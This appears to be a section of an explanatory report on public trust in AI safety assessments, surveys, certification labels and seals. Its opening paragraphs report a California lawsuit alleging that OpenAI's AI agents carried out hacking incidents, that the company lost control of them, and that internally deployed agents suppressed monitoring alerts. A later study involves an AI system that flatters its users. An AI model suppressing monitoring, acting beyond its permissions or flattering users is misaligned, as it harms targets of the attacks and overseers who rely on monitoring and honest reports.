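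Companies may not answer a government's questions fully, even when it has the power to demand answers. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be true, but it does not address the claim that OpenAI misled people about its controls.

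A trial could also test accounts that outsiders now have to take on trust. According to the state, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its August report, OpenAI wrote that its own staff had noticed unusual activity and made the connection. The two versions may be compatible, and a court could check by hearing from the people involved and reading the internal messages.

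The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from unlawful conduct. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court instead counted, for example, each person misled as a violation. An order to change its practices would probably matter more, especially if the court appointed someone to monitor compliance. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the allegations.

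Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. Bonta cites its October report that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a later research paper finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company that voluntarily publishes its failures gives a prosecutor material that a more secretive competitor does not, so the lawsuit may make some developers less candid. A law requiring developers to report such incidents would reduce this disadvantage, provided regulators also looked for companies that failed to report.

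## What makes people trust an assessment: surveys and experiments

Most people will never read a safety assessment. They are more likely to see a label on a product, or a company's statement that outside experts checked its model. Researchers have tested how people react to these labels and statements, and pollsters have asked who people want to do the checking.

The studies differ in what they count as trust. Many measure how much people say they trust a system. Some measure whether people would use it, usually in a hypothetical situation. A few test whether people rely on a system when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong, which is closest to what O'Neill calls placing trust well. A label on a badly audited product could increase both stated trust and use while leaving the public worse off.

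### Who should do the testing

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a nationally representative Gallup survey from 2025 on who should test and evaluate the safety of AI systems before release. Independent experts were the most common choice at 72%, followed by the government at 48% and each company at 37%. Respondents could evidently choose more than one answer.

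The survey did not define "independent expert", and specialists may see AI differently from the people who want them to test it. The Next Web (2026) cites a 2024 Pew survey in which 56% of AI experts, but 17% of the public, expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years.

Support for outside checks looks even higher in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a poll of 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June 2026. It found that 89% supported making AI companies publish the safety-test results of their most powerful models, and the same share supported independent review before deployment. But the published answers on disclosure range only from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose" and add up to 100%, so people without an opinion probably had to choose between support and opposition.

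Verasight asked people about a particular model, "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" Thirty per cent chose the US government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% chose the option of saying they didn't know enough about the situation. People seem to support independent review in principle without having followed any actual dispute about safety.

Preferences also vary by country. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed pairs of invented regulatory proposals to 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents chose proposals that put safety ahead of innovation 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first, but they preferred government authority to company self-regulation by only about 3 points. Respondents in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred government authority, Brazilians slightly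 favoured self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. The experiment concerned regulation in general and did not offer independent auditors as an option, so it does not contradict the American polls.

Public trust in companies' use of AI is low. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%.

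People use AI even when they don't trust it. YouGov (2026) found in February that 63% of Americans had used AI, while 58% trusted it not much or not at all. University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* describes a survey, conducted with KPMG, of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The New Times reports that 46% were willing to trust AI systems, yet 66% relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. The two percentages may cover different groups, but low stated trust doesn't guarantee caution.

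### An early test of AI labels

Brundage and colleagues cite research from several industries which found that audits made organisations' claims more credible than self-reporting alone did. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) ran one of the first studies to test this for AI, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*. They interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302 Swiss residents, representative of the population by age and gender.

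The study used a real Swiss certificate, the Digital Trust Label. Auditors check a digital service against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. A service that passes may display the label for three years, and auditors check it twice more in that time.

Each survey respondent picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison). For each, they answered "how much would you trust the AI in the scenario presented?" on a scale from 0 to 100, and a matching question about their willingness to use the AI. After reading about the label, they rated the same two systems again, assuming both had earned it.

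| Average rating out of 100 | Without label | With label |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes: trust | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| High stakes: willingness to use | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Low stakes: trust | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Low stakes: willingness to use | 71.5 | 76.2 |

All four increases were statistically significant. However, the same people gave both ratings within a 15-minute survey, and no comparison group rated the systems twice without seeing a label. Some respondents may have raised their scores because they guessed what the researchers were looking for. The survey also measured only what people said about imaginary systems, so it can't show that anyone would use a labelled product more or use it more wisely.

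The largest reported increase was in hiring, where willingness to use the tool rose from 36 to 64. The label has no criterion for how accurate an AI system's decisions are, so a tool that picked poor candidates could still earn it. Several interviewees noticed this gap, and some warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

People also misread the label. Survey respondents rated the importance of "fair user interaction" at 81 out of 100, but only 2 of the 12 interviewees thought it covered what they had expected. Respondents who value fairness that highly could easily be reassured by a check of something else.

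When an open-ended question asked who should award such a label, 49% of respondents named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and 5% a company. However, *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) found mixed preferences between self-certification and outside certification in interviews about AI labels.

### Later experiments with seals

Later experiments found less evidence that labels increase trust. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally made no difference to stated trust in an AI system. People who trusted the institution that issued the seal also trusted the system more, but this may only mean that some people are more trusting than others. OwnYourAI's *Explained or Certified?*, an AI vendor's summary of an experiment with 436 people, also reports that seals had no effect on trust.

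Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, measured an investment decision as well as an attitude. They asked 520 people in an online panel based in Germany to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest any part of it. Some got an automated adviser with no information about its quality. Others got one with either a certificate from TÜV, a German agency known for inspecting cars, or a mathematical proof that it would respect the client's preferences. A final group got a human adviser.

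Average trust in the automated advisers was 3.16 out of 5 with no information, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof, differences that could easily be due to chance. Average investments were about €51,700 with no information, €54,500 with the certificate and €56,000 with the proof, but those differences were not significant either. The amounts varied so much between people that, by a rough calculation, the data are consistent with the proof doing anything from lowering the average investment by €3,000 to raising it by €12,000. Tausch and colleagues suggest that seals might influence behaviour without people noticing, but this experiment was too small to settle whether they do.

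The proof did make people feel that they understood the adviser better, although the researchers had explained little about what such a proof involves.

News about results had a much larger effect. The researchers told half the participants that the adviser had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Average ratings of its dependability were 4.9 out of 7 after the gain and 3.4 after the loss, even though the text partly attributed the results to market conditions. People responded mainly to the investment record, although one record is weak evidence of an adviser's quality and a proof about its behaviour is stronger. Similarly, a long period without a publicised accident might improve an AI company's reputation more than a good audit would.

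Trust may also depend on what the auditor examined. *How to Certify AI* (Kahdan, Stead and Salge, 2024) found that for high-risk uses, people considered a certificate for the application itself more trustworthy than one for the development process or the company's management system. This could make it harder to win public trust with assessments of a whole company. METR and Brundage et al. favour such assessments because risks can lie outside the product.

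### Approval against performance

Medical studies show how people weigh an official approval against other information. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 3,000 US adults imagined having a rash and chose between pairs of clinics that would diagnose it with AI. The survey ran in December 2024 and on 1 January 2025. The researchers randomly varied the AI's accuracy, its approvals, its training data and whether a clinician was present.

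| Feature of the visit | Change in the chance of choosing it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist, compared with worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist, same comparison | +24.8 |
| Clinician present | +18.4 |
| Approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | +11.1 |
| Certified by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known hospital group | +11.1 |
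| Certified by the local hospital | +7.8 |

Performance was the most important single factor, but the three approvals together added 30 points, more than the 24.8 points for matching a specialist. If the effects add up, which the study did not test, respondents would slightly prefer an AI that performs worse than a general practitioner but has all three approvals to an unapproved one that performs as well as a specialist. Respondents were also told how accurate each AI was, whereas real patients usually aren't and would have to infer it from the approvals.

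Regulatory approval may also make people check less. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* reports that telling people an AI device had regulatory approval raised their odds of intending to use it by 73% and cut their odds of wanting a second opinion by 37%. Skipping a second opinion saves time when the approval was sound, but it also removes a chance to catch the regulator's mistakes.

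### Whether trust follows reliability

Researchers have to let people use good and bad versions of a system to find out whether a certificate helps them judge it. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises an experiment of this kind, in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before they started, people with a certified system reported more trust (3.53 against 3.19) and less vigilance (3.67 against 3.87) than those without one.

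Once people had used the system, its reliability mattered far more than its certificate. Badly performing systems disappointed people more if they were certified, and this lowered trust. The certificate's one benefit was that people with an unreliable system followed its correct advice more often. The reported benefit does not cover rejecting bad advice, which good judgement also requires.

The correction depends on users seeing mistakes. Someone who checks pictures for bacteria can learn within minutes that the system is poor. Ordinary use of a chatbot reveals almost nothing about whether it would help a stranger build a weapon, so a certificate could falsely reassure people about that risk for years.

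*Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that people were most likely to accept an AI assistant's wrong advice when their trust in it was 9 or 10 on the study's scale, and most likely to reject its good advice when their trust was below 5. A label that raised everyone's trust equally would therefore help people whose trust was low but harm those whose trust was already high.

How much a label should raise trust depends on how often unsound systems get one. Suppose 50 of 100 hiring tools are sound. A strict auditor passes 45 of the sound tools and 5 of the unsound ones, so a labelled tool has a 90% chance of being sound (45 out of 50). A lax auditor passes the same 45 sound tools and 40 of the unsound ones, so the chance is only 53% (45 out of 85), barely above the 50% chance before any audit. Customers would see the same label in both cases. Publishing how many applicants fail would help them tell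 the two auditors apart, though a high pass rate could also mean that only companies with sound tools apply.

Scharowski and colleagues point out that when labels are voluntary, a missing label may mean that a product failed its audit or that nobody audited it. A missing bias audit in New York could likewise have several explanations.

### Admitting faults

A candid assessment might lower trust in a system while helping people use it better, but the evidence for this is thin. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested 2,610 people with an AI system that flattered its users. Telling people they were dealing with an AI had no detectable effect. A warning about the flattery lowered trust in the system's morality by 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11, and made people slightly less likely to say they would return. But the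 warnings had little effect on how far the AI's advice swayed people, so measuring only stated trust would have made the warning about flattery look effective.

Disclosure can also mislead. In an experiment with 433 people, Lin and Zhang found that labelling science texts as AI-generated made correct information seem less credible. The label identified a text's source but not its quality, so readers had little basis for deciding which texts to doubt. Specific information may work better. According to the vendor's summary of *Explained or Certified?*, explanations of how an AI system reached its output improved people's factual understanding of the system, while seals did not increase trust.

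Bracic and colleagues' results give developers some reason to be candid. Patients preferred an AI trained on data representative of the US population by 12 percentage points over one whose training data they knew nothing about. When they learned that the data were disproportionately white, male and wealthy, they chose the AI about as often as when they learned nothing. Disclosing such a flaw might deter more patients outside a survey, where a competitor or a journalist could draw attention to it.

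None of these experiments gave people an actual frontier safety report. In a useful test, one group would read a short summary, a second would read a summary that included failed tests, and a third would read one that also identified what the company had redacted. Each group would then use systems of known quality, so researchers could see which version helped people decide when to rely on the systems.

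### What lay people and patients contribute

Researchers studying public participation mostly ask people to comment on a label after experts have chosen what to assess. OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?* summarises interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 lay users. Both groups wanted independent certifiers and continued monitoring, but the experts wanted a new check whenever the system changed, while the lay users preferred a yearly one. People are used to yearly checks on cars and company accounts, but these would miss most changes to a frontier model, so auditors cannot simply adopt the lay users' schedule.

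Patients can still improve how an assessment communicates its results. In *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, patients reviewed prototype labels for medical AI and asked for accuracy figures, regulatory approval status and frank statements of a system's limits. Some said the screen about limitations would prompt them to ask their clinician questions. These comments on a prototype don't establish that the label would improve patients' decisions.

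People affected by a system can also supply evidence that its developer lacks, as the Austin school district did when it recorded Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. Involving them before an audit might have exposed the confusion over "fair user interaction" early enough for the auditors to change the criterion. Scharowski and colleagues recommend such dialogue, but the studies of labels do not test whether it makes assessments more accurate or trust better placed.
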